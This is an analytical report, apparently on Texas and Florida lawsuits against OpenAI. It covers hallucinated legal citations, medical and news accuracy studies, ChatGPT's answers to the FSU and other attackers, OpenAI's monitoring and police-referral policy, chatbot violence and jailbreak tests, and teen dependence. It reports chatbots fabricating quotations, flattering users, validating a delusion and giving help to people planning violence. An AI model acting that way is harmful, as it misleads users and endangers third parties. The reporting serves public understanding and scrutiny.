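Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that has a probability *p* of guessing correctly can expect *p* points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Now suppose a wrong answer costs three points. The expected score from guessing becomes

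*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Under this second rule, a model does better to admit ignorance unless it is fairly sure. The researchers argued that most tests of language models use the first rule, and that developers who compete on those tests end up with models that bluff.

They illustrated this with two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 per cent right but only 26 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A ranking based only on right answers would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

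A user can't see any of this. The model often writes a guess in the same style as a fact, unless engineers have trained it to signal doubt.

### Invented citations in court

Klibanoff and Smalley do not name the humiliated professionals in their reports on the Texas petition, and Florida lists fines against lawyers without naming them. Of those fines, the $5,000 penalty in New York is almost certainly from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a brief cited seven nonexistent cases. The $10,000 penalty in California fits *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve a brief he had already written.

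The best account of a Texas case is *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), by Jennifer Walker Elrod, chief judge of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The case began in the Southern District of Texas as a dispute over identity theft. The trial judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees for failing to investigate the claim. Another lawyer at the firm, Heather Hersh, signed the reply brief in the appeal against that order.

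The appeal succeeded, but the judges found 16 fabricated quotations in Hersh's brief and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Most of the quotations were attributed to real decisions. In one of the misstatements, Hersh wrote that an earlier court had reversed a penalty that it had upheld. When the judges asked for an explanation, she replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the free databases she named and couldn't find the quotations. Two other products she named were generative AI tools. She admitted to using AI only when the judges asked her directly, and said she had used it just to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe that her use was so limited. They ordered her to pay $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming.

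Elrod doesn't identify the tool, so the case is evidence of a problem with generative AI, but not specifically with ChatGPT. She also writes that early briefs cited nonexistent cases, which anyone could discover by looking them up, but that briefs now often attribute made-up quotations to real cases. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

In a state case in Travis County, the lawyer did name ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025) reports that Judge Maya Guerra Gamble dismissed a motion by Lawrence Chang at a September 2025 hearing after finding that at least six of the cases he cited did not support what he had written. Chang first blamed a research tool in the legal database Westlaw. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* reports that he later concluded the errors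 came from pasting his draft into ChatGPT's legal tool to improve the writing. He said ChatGPT had changed some of his citations and added others.

If that is accurate, it helps Texas more than the typical case does, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for smoother sentences may not expect it to change the precedents, while one who asks for precedents should expect to check them. A language model that rewrites a document generates all of the text again, including the citations, and can replace a case name with a more probable one. Chang still admitted that he had not checked the result.

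Elrod cites a database by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, who had counted 239 US cases of lawyers submitting AI hallucinations as of 18 February 2026. She also lists eleven examples from lower courts in her region, seven of them in Texas. These numbers show that the problem is common enough to trouble judges, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used a chatbot and filed an accurate brief. Not every penalty over AI involves a false answer. A federal judge punished a Dallas lawyer for not disclosing the use of ChatGPT to write part of a client's sworn declaration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use*.

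Elrod writes that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight" and cites OpenAI's September 2025 post. That post is more hopeful. In it, OpenAI accepts that no model will know everything but argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

### Medical, financial and news examples

Florida offers further examples of bad advice, and Texas probably repeats many of them. They are weaker than they first appear.

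On medicine, Florida cites *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine by Andrew Bean and colleagues. They gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbot users did no better than the others. Florida summarises this as the AI misdiagnosing people as often as they misdiagnose themselves.

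In the experiment, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. When members of the public consulted the chatbots instead, the figure was below 35 per cent. People left out symptoms and did not always pick out the correct suggestion from those the chatbot offered. The models also made errors. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The lower figure is the relevant one for a product sold to ordinary people, and it supports a claim that ChatGPT disappoints as a health adviser better than a claim that it lacks medical knowledge.

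The financial example comes from a March 2026 CNBC article in which reporter Ryan Ermey asked ChatGPT for help with his taxes and showed the answers to experts. Florida quotes one line, "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). This is one person's test, and Florida does not identify anyone who paid the wrong tax or lost money because of such advice.

Florida also cites a 2025 study by European broadcasters and the BBC to claim that AI chatbots get about 45 per cent of questions about world events wrong. Journalists from 22 media organisations reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT and three competitors, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Many of those problems concerned sources, such as missing or misleading references. About 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems. Google's Gemini raised the average, with significant problems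 in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other chatbot. ChatGPT's rate must therefore have been below 38 per cent, which is poor for a news source but lower than Florida's figure.

Texas also quotes conspiracy theories from a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Users had chosen to share those conversations through public links, so the quotations show what ChatGPT can produce but are weak evidence of how often it does so.

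### Advertisements and warnings

OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT for nearly all of these uses. Florida describes an advertisement in which ChatGPT helps a family tamale business with pricing, code, broken machinery and staff matters. On a help page, OpenAI recommends its research feature for "strategy, reports, and literature reviews" and promises answers with citations. In July 2025 it made the testable claim that its ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science work.

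OpenAI warns users below the chat box, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In its terms of use, it tells people not to treat answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. In October 2025, it revised its usage policies to bar tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Altman said on the company's podcast in June 2025 that people trust ChatGPT a great deal even though it hallucinates, and added, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

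These warnings make it hard to argue that OpenAI hid the problem. They are less useful to someone deciding whether to act on an answer, because the same line appears below the chat box whether the answer is correct or dangerous. Nelson presumably saw it or something like it many times and still believed that ChatGPT had to be right. Texas can also point out that OpenAI undermines its own warnings by encouraging people to use ChatGPT for their health care. How much a user's disregard of a warning should matter is a separate dispute.

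### How often newer versions are wrong

Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* summarises the petition as describing a chatbot that "often gives harmful advice". Most of the failures above involve GPT-4o or older models, and measured error rates have fallen since. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results on prompts typical of real use. About 21 per cent of GPT-4o's answers had at least one major factual error, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-5 and 5 per cent for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. OpenAI ran the test itself and used another language model to find the errors.

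In March 2026 it reported that individual statements by GPT-5.4 were 33 per cent less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2, on prompts where users had previously complained of mistakes. Whole answers were only 18 per cent less likely to contain an error. The two figures differ because one false statement is enough to spoil a long answer. If an answer makes 20 independent statements and each has a 3 per cent chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is

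1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 per cent.

Cutting the chance of error per statement to 2 per cent still leaves about a 33 per cent chance of at least one error in 20 statements, if errors are independent. A model can therefore make far fewer errors per statement while a user who needs every line to be right, such as a lawyer writing a brief, notices less improvement.

Averages also hide errors on the questions where mistakes are most dangerous. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found ChatGPT Health's crisis banner unreliable in their 2026 test, also compared the feature's advice with doctors' judgments of how urgently each patient needed care. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke but underrated 52 per cent of emergencies overall, sometimes advising patients who needed a hospital immediately to see a doctor within a day or two. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use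 the feature. Real users can ask follow-up questions and add details, which might correct some of these errors. But the people in Bean's experiment could do that too, and they did much worse than the chatbots alone.

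## Mass shootings and help with violence

The drug advice and the invented court cases hurt the people who asked for them. In the violent incidents, ChatGPT's answers were mostly accurate, and most of the people who died had no part in the conversation. When Texas's lawyers write that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", they mean both that ChatGPT gave attackers useful information or approval and that OpenAI had signs of danger in its users' messages and warned nobody. A transcript can prove the first accusation, but to prove the second, a plaintiff needs OpenAI's own records of what its filters flagged and what its staff decided.

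Summaries of the petition name two attacks, both outside Texas. One was at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025, and the other was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists several more incidents in its complaint. The only one in Texas is Zane Shamblin's suicide, which Florida counts among its examples of ChatGPT "fueling violence". Florida also cites the deaths of two University of South Florida students, but it is unclear whether Texas does. Attacks elsewhere are weak support for Paxton's claim that OpenAI harmed Texans, though they can show that a product sold in Texas is dangerous.

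### The shooting at Florida State University

Just before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire in and around the Florida State University student union in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the catering company Aramark, and injured six other people. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university.

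Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in a federal court in Florida on 10 May 2026. Reporters have been able to check much of her account because the State Attorney's Office released thousands of records from the case, including chats, according to the Tallahassee television station WTXL. Madison Askins, a student who survived a gunshot wound, filed her own *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in the same court. Unlike Joshi, she named Altman as a defendant.

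For months Ikner used ChatGPT much as other students do, for help with homework and exercise routines and advice on clothes and dating. He also told it that he was lonely and depressed and didn't fit in. ChatGPT suggested that he see a therapist. When he asked about suicide, it answered mostly with statistics, and Joshi counts only two times that it gave him a crisis line.

Other conversations were about Hitler, political violence and the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. In the month before the attack, Ikner asked about earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked.

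On the day of the attack, Ikner was upset about a girl, and ChatGPT tried to console him, according to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT described the likely news coverage, vigils and arguments over gun laws. He also asked how many victims it takes to attract national attention, whether most school shooters are convicted, and when the student union is busiest. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* reports that the attack began within the period ChatGPT had named.

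Over about two hours, he mixed these questions with others about a shotgun and a handgun. Orlando Weekly reports that ChatGPT at one point asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and offered to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked about the shotgun's safety catch, and ChatGPT explained it.

That last answer is the most shocking, but it probably had little effect. According to Joshi, the shotgun failed to fire, and Ikner went back to his car for the handgun. Florida's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT explained the handgun to him "minutes before" the attack, but the final request in the published logs concerns the shotgun. The answer about the student union could have mattered more, since it may have affected when he attacked and how many people were there. But as an FSU student, he probably already knew that the union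 fills up at lunchtime.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri similarly told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had answered with factual information available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan mass shooting*.

He is largely right about the individual answers. Gun makers publish manuals, and newspapers have written at length about how the media cover massacres. His reply is less convincing about the conversation as a whole. Someone who looks these things up online uses several websites, none of which receives all of the questions. If Ikner asked his questions in a single chat, as the two-hour sequence suggests, the model's input when it answered about the student union already included his question about a shooting at the same university. Joshi says that ChatGPT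 failed to "connect the dots". She also notes that days earlier it had recalled Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity, so it could use details from his past conversations.

She has less evidence of approval. She alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner, agreed that he was rational, and helped convince him that change can require violence. But the replies she quotes about shootings are neutral, and none resembles the "You're just ready" that ChatGPT wrote to Shamblin.

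Nothing published so far suggests that OpenAI's filters flagged Ikner's messages before the attack or that any employee read them. Joshi alleges that the product should have sent them to a human reviewer but didn't. OpenAI says it volunteered information to the police after the shooting, according to Fortune (2026).

### The criminal cases in Florida

In April 2026, Ikner was awaiting trial on charges of murder and attempted murder, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). There appears to have been no verdict by early December.

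Florida's statewide prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others, and its rules for reporting crimes. Those documents could show whether OpenAI lacked an adequate procedure or had one that its staff failed to follow.

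*Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the investigation was still under way on 8 September. The state has apparently charged neither OpenAI nor any of its employees. Uthmeier announced that day that he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes. He may want heavier penalties or a clearer offence, but the request also suggests some doubt that existing law covers OpenAI. Rohrer also reported that, later that month, Uthmeier asked the court in Florida's civil case to stop the company from developing new models.

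### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in north-eastern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. Florida's lawyers wrote that she "killed nine people", and Texas's reportedly wrote the same. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) first announced a higher number of victims but later counted eight, so nine is the number of deaths including the attacker's.

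OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In June 2025, its monitoring flagged the account for messages about violence. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that she had described scenarios involving guns over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged managers to tell the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI later said that it referred users to the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that standard. It contacted the RCMP after the shooting.

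Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after her first was closed. OpenAI said it discovered the second account only after the police published her name.

On 26 February OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, describing its changes. It had relaxed its standard so that staff could refer a user who had not named a target, a weapon and a time. It would also consult specialists in mental health and behaviour on difficult cases, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and work harder to catch banned users who return. It said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it closed in June. In April Altman apologised to the town in a letter, but David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

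The admission may count for less in court than it did in the news, even though it sounds like a confession of fault. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might then avoid making improvements. The employees' discussion in June 2025 came before the shooting, so that rule doesn't exclude it. The discussion shows that people at OpenAI had read the messages and that some of them foresaw real violence, and Joshi has no comparable evidence.

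British Columbia has reportedly sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, claiming that a warning to the police could have prevented the shooting. Several of the victims' families had already sued there, alleging that OpenAI's managers overruled their own safety staff.

It is unclear what a warning to police would have achieved. Officers had already gone to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. OpenAI can argue that one more report would have changed nothing. The plaintiffs can answer that officers who already had a file on Van Rootselaar would have taken a report about gun violence more seriously than a tip about a stranger. But eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a single visit in June might not have been enough.

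It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT helped her. The family of a girl who survived severe injuries alleges that it gave Van Rootselaar guidance for planning the attack, but most of the conversations remain unpublished. Florida, in its one sentence on the case, says that the killings followed "extensive conversations with ChatGPT", which describes only the order of events. Tumbler Ridge is good evidence that OpenAI failed to pass on a warning, but not yet that ChatGPT assisted an attacker.

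### When a company should report a user to the police

In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can close accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said in the same post that it was not reporting self-harm cases.

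OpenAI had little legal obligation to do even that. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many states adopted some form of the rule, but Texas did not. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a psychiatric patient had said that he felt like killing his stepfather and later did so. The Texas Supreme Court declined to make mental health professionals liable for failing to warn such victims. It would be odd for a Texas court to require more of a software company than of a psychiatrist who has met the patient. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs sued in California, where *Tarasoff* gives their claims more support, though OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist.

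Even a company that wants to report dangerous users has trouble identifying them, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one user in ten million is planning a massacre. Suppose also that he asks five questions, each of them 20 times as likely to come from a person like him as from anyone else. A filter that looks at a single question puts the odds that he is an attacker at

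20 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 500,000,

and has every reason to let it pass. If the five questions are independent pieces of evidence, a system that considers all of them together gets

20⁵ / 10,000,000 = 0.32,

which is a probability of about 24 per cent. That is easily enough to justify having a person read the conversation. But roughly three of every four users flagged in this way would still be harmless, perhaps crime novelists, worried students or teenagers with a morbid interest in Columbine.

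A mistaken report may bring armed officers to the home of a disturbed young person, and OpenAI gave the distress this could cause as one reason for its caution. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, including some it would have persuaded to get help. Closer monitoring also reduces everyone else's privacy.

These drawbacks are mainly a reason to avoid automatic reporting. They matter less in Van Rootselaar's case, because trained staff had already read her messages, found them serious enough to close the account and, in several instances, wanted to call the police. Reporting only cases that reach that point would produce far fewer false alarms than forwarding everything the filters catch. OpenAI's new standard is close to this, and it is hard to see a good reason for waiting until after a massacre to adopt it.

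A lower threshold for calling the police would have made no difference in the FSU shooting, because apparently nobody at OpenAI had read Ikner's chats. To catch him, the company would have needed software that could assess his questions together and reviewers who could act within about two hours.

Texas's proposed injunction, as reported so far, doesn't address this problem. Smalley describes a demand that ChatGPT stop giving tips on how to commit violence, but no demand that OpenAI warn anyone. The ban on tips could also be difficult to apply. An explanation of a gun's safety catch is useful to an attacker, but a cautious gun owner should know it too. A question about a building's opening hours or busy periods seems unrelated to violence unless it is read with the rest of the chat.

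### The other incidents that Florida cites

Florida's best example of approval is the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in August 2025. When he told ChatGPT that he suspected her of poisoning him, it assured him that he was not crazy. It also said a receipt for Chinese food contained symbols representing her and a demon. If ChatGPT contributed to the killing, it did so by agreeing with a delusion that gave him a motive, since he didn't need information from a chatbot to attack an elderly woman in her home. The case is therefore more like those of Adam Raine and Shamblin than the FSU shooting, and it raises the same doubt about causation as theirs. Florida also mentions a man in Maine who killed his wife after long daily sessions with ChatGPT, but it quotes none of the chatbot's replies to him.

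Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, used ChatGPT for planning. It answered questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law. Livelsberger shot himself, and nobody else died. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and had warned him against illegal activity, and it later gave much the same reply about FSU.

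In two further cases, Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped someone hide a crime. In one, Darron Lee, a former American football player whom prosecutors suspect of stabbing his girlfriend to death, asked whether a fall could explain puncture wounds. ChatGPT answered and offered to help him check whether the details fitted. If the transcript is accurate, ChatGPT behaved badly, but its answers can't have contributed to her death if she was already dead when he asked.

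The other case concerns the deaths of two University of South Florida students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, in April 2026. Florida alleges that Hisham Abugharbieh, the man accused of killing them, plotted the killings with ChatGPT, which "advised" him on disposing of bodies. But according to news reports of the prosecutors' court filing, he asked days before the students disappeared what would happen if someone put a person in a rubbish container, and ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous. He then asked how anyone would find out. ChatGPT's reply is weak evidence against OpenAI, though the questions may be strong evidence against Abugharbieh. However, nobody appears to have followed up on the exchange, so the case fits the accusation that OpenAI missed warnings better than Florida's accusation that ChatGPT helped plot the killings.

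### Tests of chatbots' help with violence

*Killer Apps* (2026) is the closest test to Ikner's conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group behind *Fake Friend*, worked with CNN in late 2025 to test ten chatbots for the study. Researchers posed as teenage boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Half the scenarios were set in the United States and half in Ireland. The researchers first hinted at distress or an interest in violence, then asked about past attacks, and finally asked about targets and weapons.

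On average the chatbots helped in about three quarters of cases and discouraged the user in 12 per cent. ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent. Anthropic's Claude did best, refusing about two thirds of the time.

OpenAI called the methods flawed and misleading and said that it had since improved its model. The researchers counted some ordinary information as help, such as a map of a school, so the 61 per cent figure does not mean that ChatGPT wrote an attack plan that often. But they gave all ten chatbots the same scenarios and scored them in the same way, and Claude refused much more often. This suggests that ChatGPT's answers resulted at least partly from how OpenAI had trained it. The comparison helps plaintiffs such as Joshi, who have to argue that a safer design was possible.

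In October 2025, NBC News tested whether OpenAI's models would help with explosives and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. o4-mini complied 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 49 per cent, while the full GPT-5 refused all 20 attempts. ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 mini when they had used up their allowance of the main model, so its safety could depend on how much someone had already used it that day. The test has little bearing on the shootings, because in the published logs Ikner asked directly, without a jailbreak.

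Florida also cites *ChatGPT Gave Me Chilling Advice—as I Simulated Planning a Mass Shooting* (2026), by the Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman. When he mentioned school shootings and asked about rifles using a free account, ChatGPT told him that a particular rifle model "could be a great choice for your needs". One reporter's attempt can't show how often ChatGPT gives such answers, but it shows that ChatGPT could still give one a year after the attack at FSU. Many of the incidents in Florida's complaint involved GPT-4o, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. OpenAI had withdrawn that model from ChatGPT by the time Follman published his article, so removing it did not solve the problem.

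None of these tests compared a chatbot with a search engine. An experiment could give volunteers a harmless planning task with the same structure, such as finding the best time and place to hand out leaflets on a campus, and measure how much faster or better they did with ChatGPT than with a search engine. Without such a comparison, OpenAI's argument that the information was available anyway is plausible but unproven.

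### What aiding and abetting requires

Giving an attacker something useful does not by itself make a person legally responsible for the attack. Under the Texas Penal Code, someone is responsible for another person's crime if he encourages or aids it with "intent to promote or assist the commission of the offense". Florida juries likewise have to find that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something to help bring it about.

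Uthmeier's remark about charging ChatGPT with murder doesn't address the requirement of intent. If a man in a gun shop had answered Ikner's questions over those two hours, including the ones about a shooting at FSU and the busiest time at its student union, a jury might well conclude that he had guessed that Ikner was planning a shooting. It would still have to decide whether he wanted the shooting to happen or didn't care, and the neutral tone of the answers suggests indifference. Prosecutors might find it easier to charge him with manslaughter through extreme carelessness, which doesn't require that intent.

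ChatGPT isn't a person, so the state would need to prove the intent of someone at OpenAI. In the FSU case, nobody there seems to have known about Ikner until after the shooting. In the Tumbler Ridge case, several employees knew about Van Rootselaar, but the company responded by closing her account, which is close to the opposite of assisting her. Staying silent about a possible crime does not normally count as aiding it unless the law imposes a duty to speak.

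Civil law is only slightly more favourable to the plaintiffs. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State sued social media companies under a federal terrorism law, arguing that the companies had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. ChatGPT's role is more active than Twitter's was, because it writes an answer for each user instead of displaying other people's posts. Its participation is therefore easier to show, but it is no easier to show that OpenAI was aware of that participation. The Texas Supreme Court has not decided whether Texas law allows civil claims for aiding and abetting at all.

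Paxton has avoided these difficulties by not bringing such a claim. He uses the phrase "aided and abetted" in his account of the harms, but neither of his two counts depends on it. He does need to show a false or misleading statement, and the shootings fit that requirement badly. In the petition, he blames the attacks partly on OpenAI's misrepresentations, but nobody has suggested that Ikner or Van Rootselaar chose ChatGPT because they believed advertisements that called it safe.

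The most promising statement for Texas is probably OpenAI's August 2025 description of how it sends the conversations of people planning violence to human reviewers. OpenAI made it four months after the FSU shooting, so it doesn't help Texas with that case. But if Van Rootselaar wrote about violence on her second account after that date and no reviewer saw it, Texas could argue that OpenAI had described a safeguard that did not work as the public would have understood it. OpenAI's records of that account would show whether this happened.

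## Dependence among minors and loss of critical thinking

Texas also alleges harm from ordinary uses of ChatGPT, such as chatting after school or getting help with an essay. In Law360's summary, the petition describes a chatbot that "is addictive to children", and Paxton's press release says users have lost critical thinking skills. If these allegations are true, the harms would affect far more Texans than the suicides and shootings, but they are harder to prove because a transcript can't show someone losing a skill.

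### From a friendly design to a habit

Paxton's press release mentions only one design feature, fake compassion. The Florida Attorney General's Office names several more, and Texas's lawyers probably repeat them. One is anthropomorphism, which means presenting a machine as if it had human feelings or character. ChatGPT calls itself "I", writes as though it felt concern, and is available at any hour. It also tends to agree with users and praise them, and often ends answers by suggesting what to discuss next. Florida alleges that these features turn occasional use into a habit, which gives OpenAI more training data, more paying subscribers and a higher market value.

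Florida's most detailed example concerns an adult, Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school. He discussed mathematics with ChatGPT for weeks. It convinced him that he had made a discovery that could break modern encryption, and told him that he needed a paid subscription to develop it further. He bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later examined the chats and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. The case includes both the flattery and the purchase that followed, but it is poor evidence of what usually happens to teenagers.

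Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people, but OpenAI has described it as a mistake in training. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a 2025 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, offers the best evidence about the company's motives. It reported that in tests before the April 2025 update, one version of the model made people more likely to return each day. Staff who checked its tone found it too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released that version anyway. This suggests the company once put return visits ahead of an internal warning, though it doesn't show that anyone set out to make users dependent.

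OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it cares less about time spent than about whether people get done what they came to do, and that it tracks whether they come back. Long chats raise OpenAI's computing costs, and subscribers on a fixed monthly price pay no more for them. But heavy users have more reason to subscribe, and OpenAI began showing advertisements to some adults in 2026. It therefore has a financial reason to encourage frequent use, though probably a weaker one than a social network that earns almost all its revenue from advertising.

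### The survey behind "one in three"

To show how common the habit is, Florida cites a Common Sense Media finding that one in three teens use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Texas reportedly cites it too. The figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), the research organisation NORC interviewed them between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It recruited 719 from a randomly selected panel and 341 from a panel that was not randomly selected.

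The survey asked about "AI companions", which it defined as digital friends or characters available for conversation at any time. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that this could include purpose-built apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, as well as general tools such as ChatGPT. The one-in-three figure therefore isn't specific to ChatGPT. Michael Robb, who led the research, acknowledged in an interview with Education Week (2025) that confusion about the term might have inflated the numbers a bit, but he thought a lot of children were probably still using companions.

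It is also unclear what the third is a third of. EMARKETER gives it as a share of all teens, while Education Week gives it as a share of those who have used a companion, who were 72 per cent of the sample. On the second reading, the share of all teens would be

0.72 × 0.33 ≈ 24 per cent.

Social interaction is also a broad category, which includes practising a conversation. Pew Research Center asked US teens a narrower question in autumn 2025 and got a much smaller number. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12 per cent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, while more than half had used one to find information or do schoolwork.

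### Heavy use, dependence and addiction

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 20 per cent said a month without it would be very or somewhat hard. Among daily users the figure was 42 per cent, though only 11 per cent chose "very hard". The director of the group's youth AI research treats these answers as signs of dependency (Zimmermann, *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*).

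They might also be signs that AI is useful. Many adults would find it hard to go a month without a car. Of the children who used AI for homework, 16 per cent had trouble starting or finishing it without AI. Addiction usually means that someone has lost control over a habit and continues despite serious harm. The World Health Organization requires both for gaming disorder, perhaps the closest recognised diagnosis, and normally expects the pattern to last a year. It has no equivalent diagnosis for chatbots. The survey's definition of AI also included search summaries and image generators, so a child who would miss AI might not be thinking of a chatbot.

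In the same survey, 54 per cent of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media accepts that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, in which case AI would not be the cause. A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8 per cent of all those surveyed, sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

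Florida relies on a 2026 study by Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University as evidence of addiction itself. They analysed 318 Reddit posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 and wrote about relying too much on a chatbot. Across the posts, they found all six signs that psychologists associate with behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and a need to use the chatbot more and more. Some of the teenagers described losing sleep, falling behind at school and damaging their relationships. These are warning signs, but the study can't show how common the problem is, because people worried about their habits are the most likely to write such posts. The posts came from a forum about Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, but Florida's lawyers wrote that the study concerned attachment to "AI such as ChatGPT".

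The best experiment on ChatGPT is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether each person typed or spoke to it, whether the voice was neutral or engaging, and whether the conversations were personal. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

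Florida reports correctly that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much time to spend, so this finding is a correlation, and its cause is as uncertain as in the survey of children. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers found no significant effect from any of the conditions they assigned at random. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how participants would have felt without one. They used it for only a little over five minutes a day on average, and none were minors.

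In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It didn't report how many were under 18.

### How Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens

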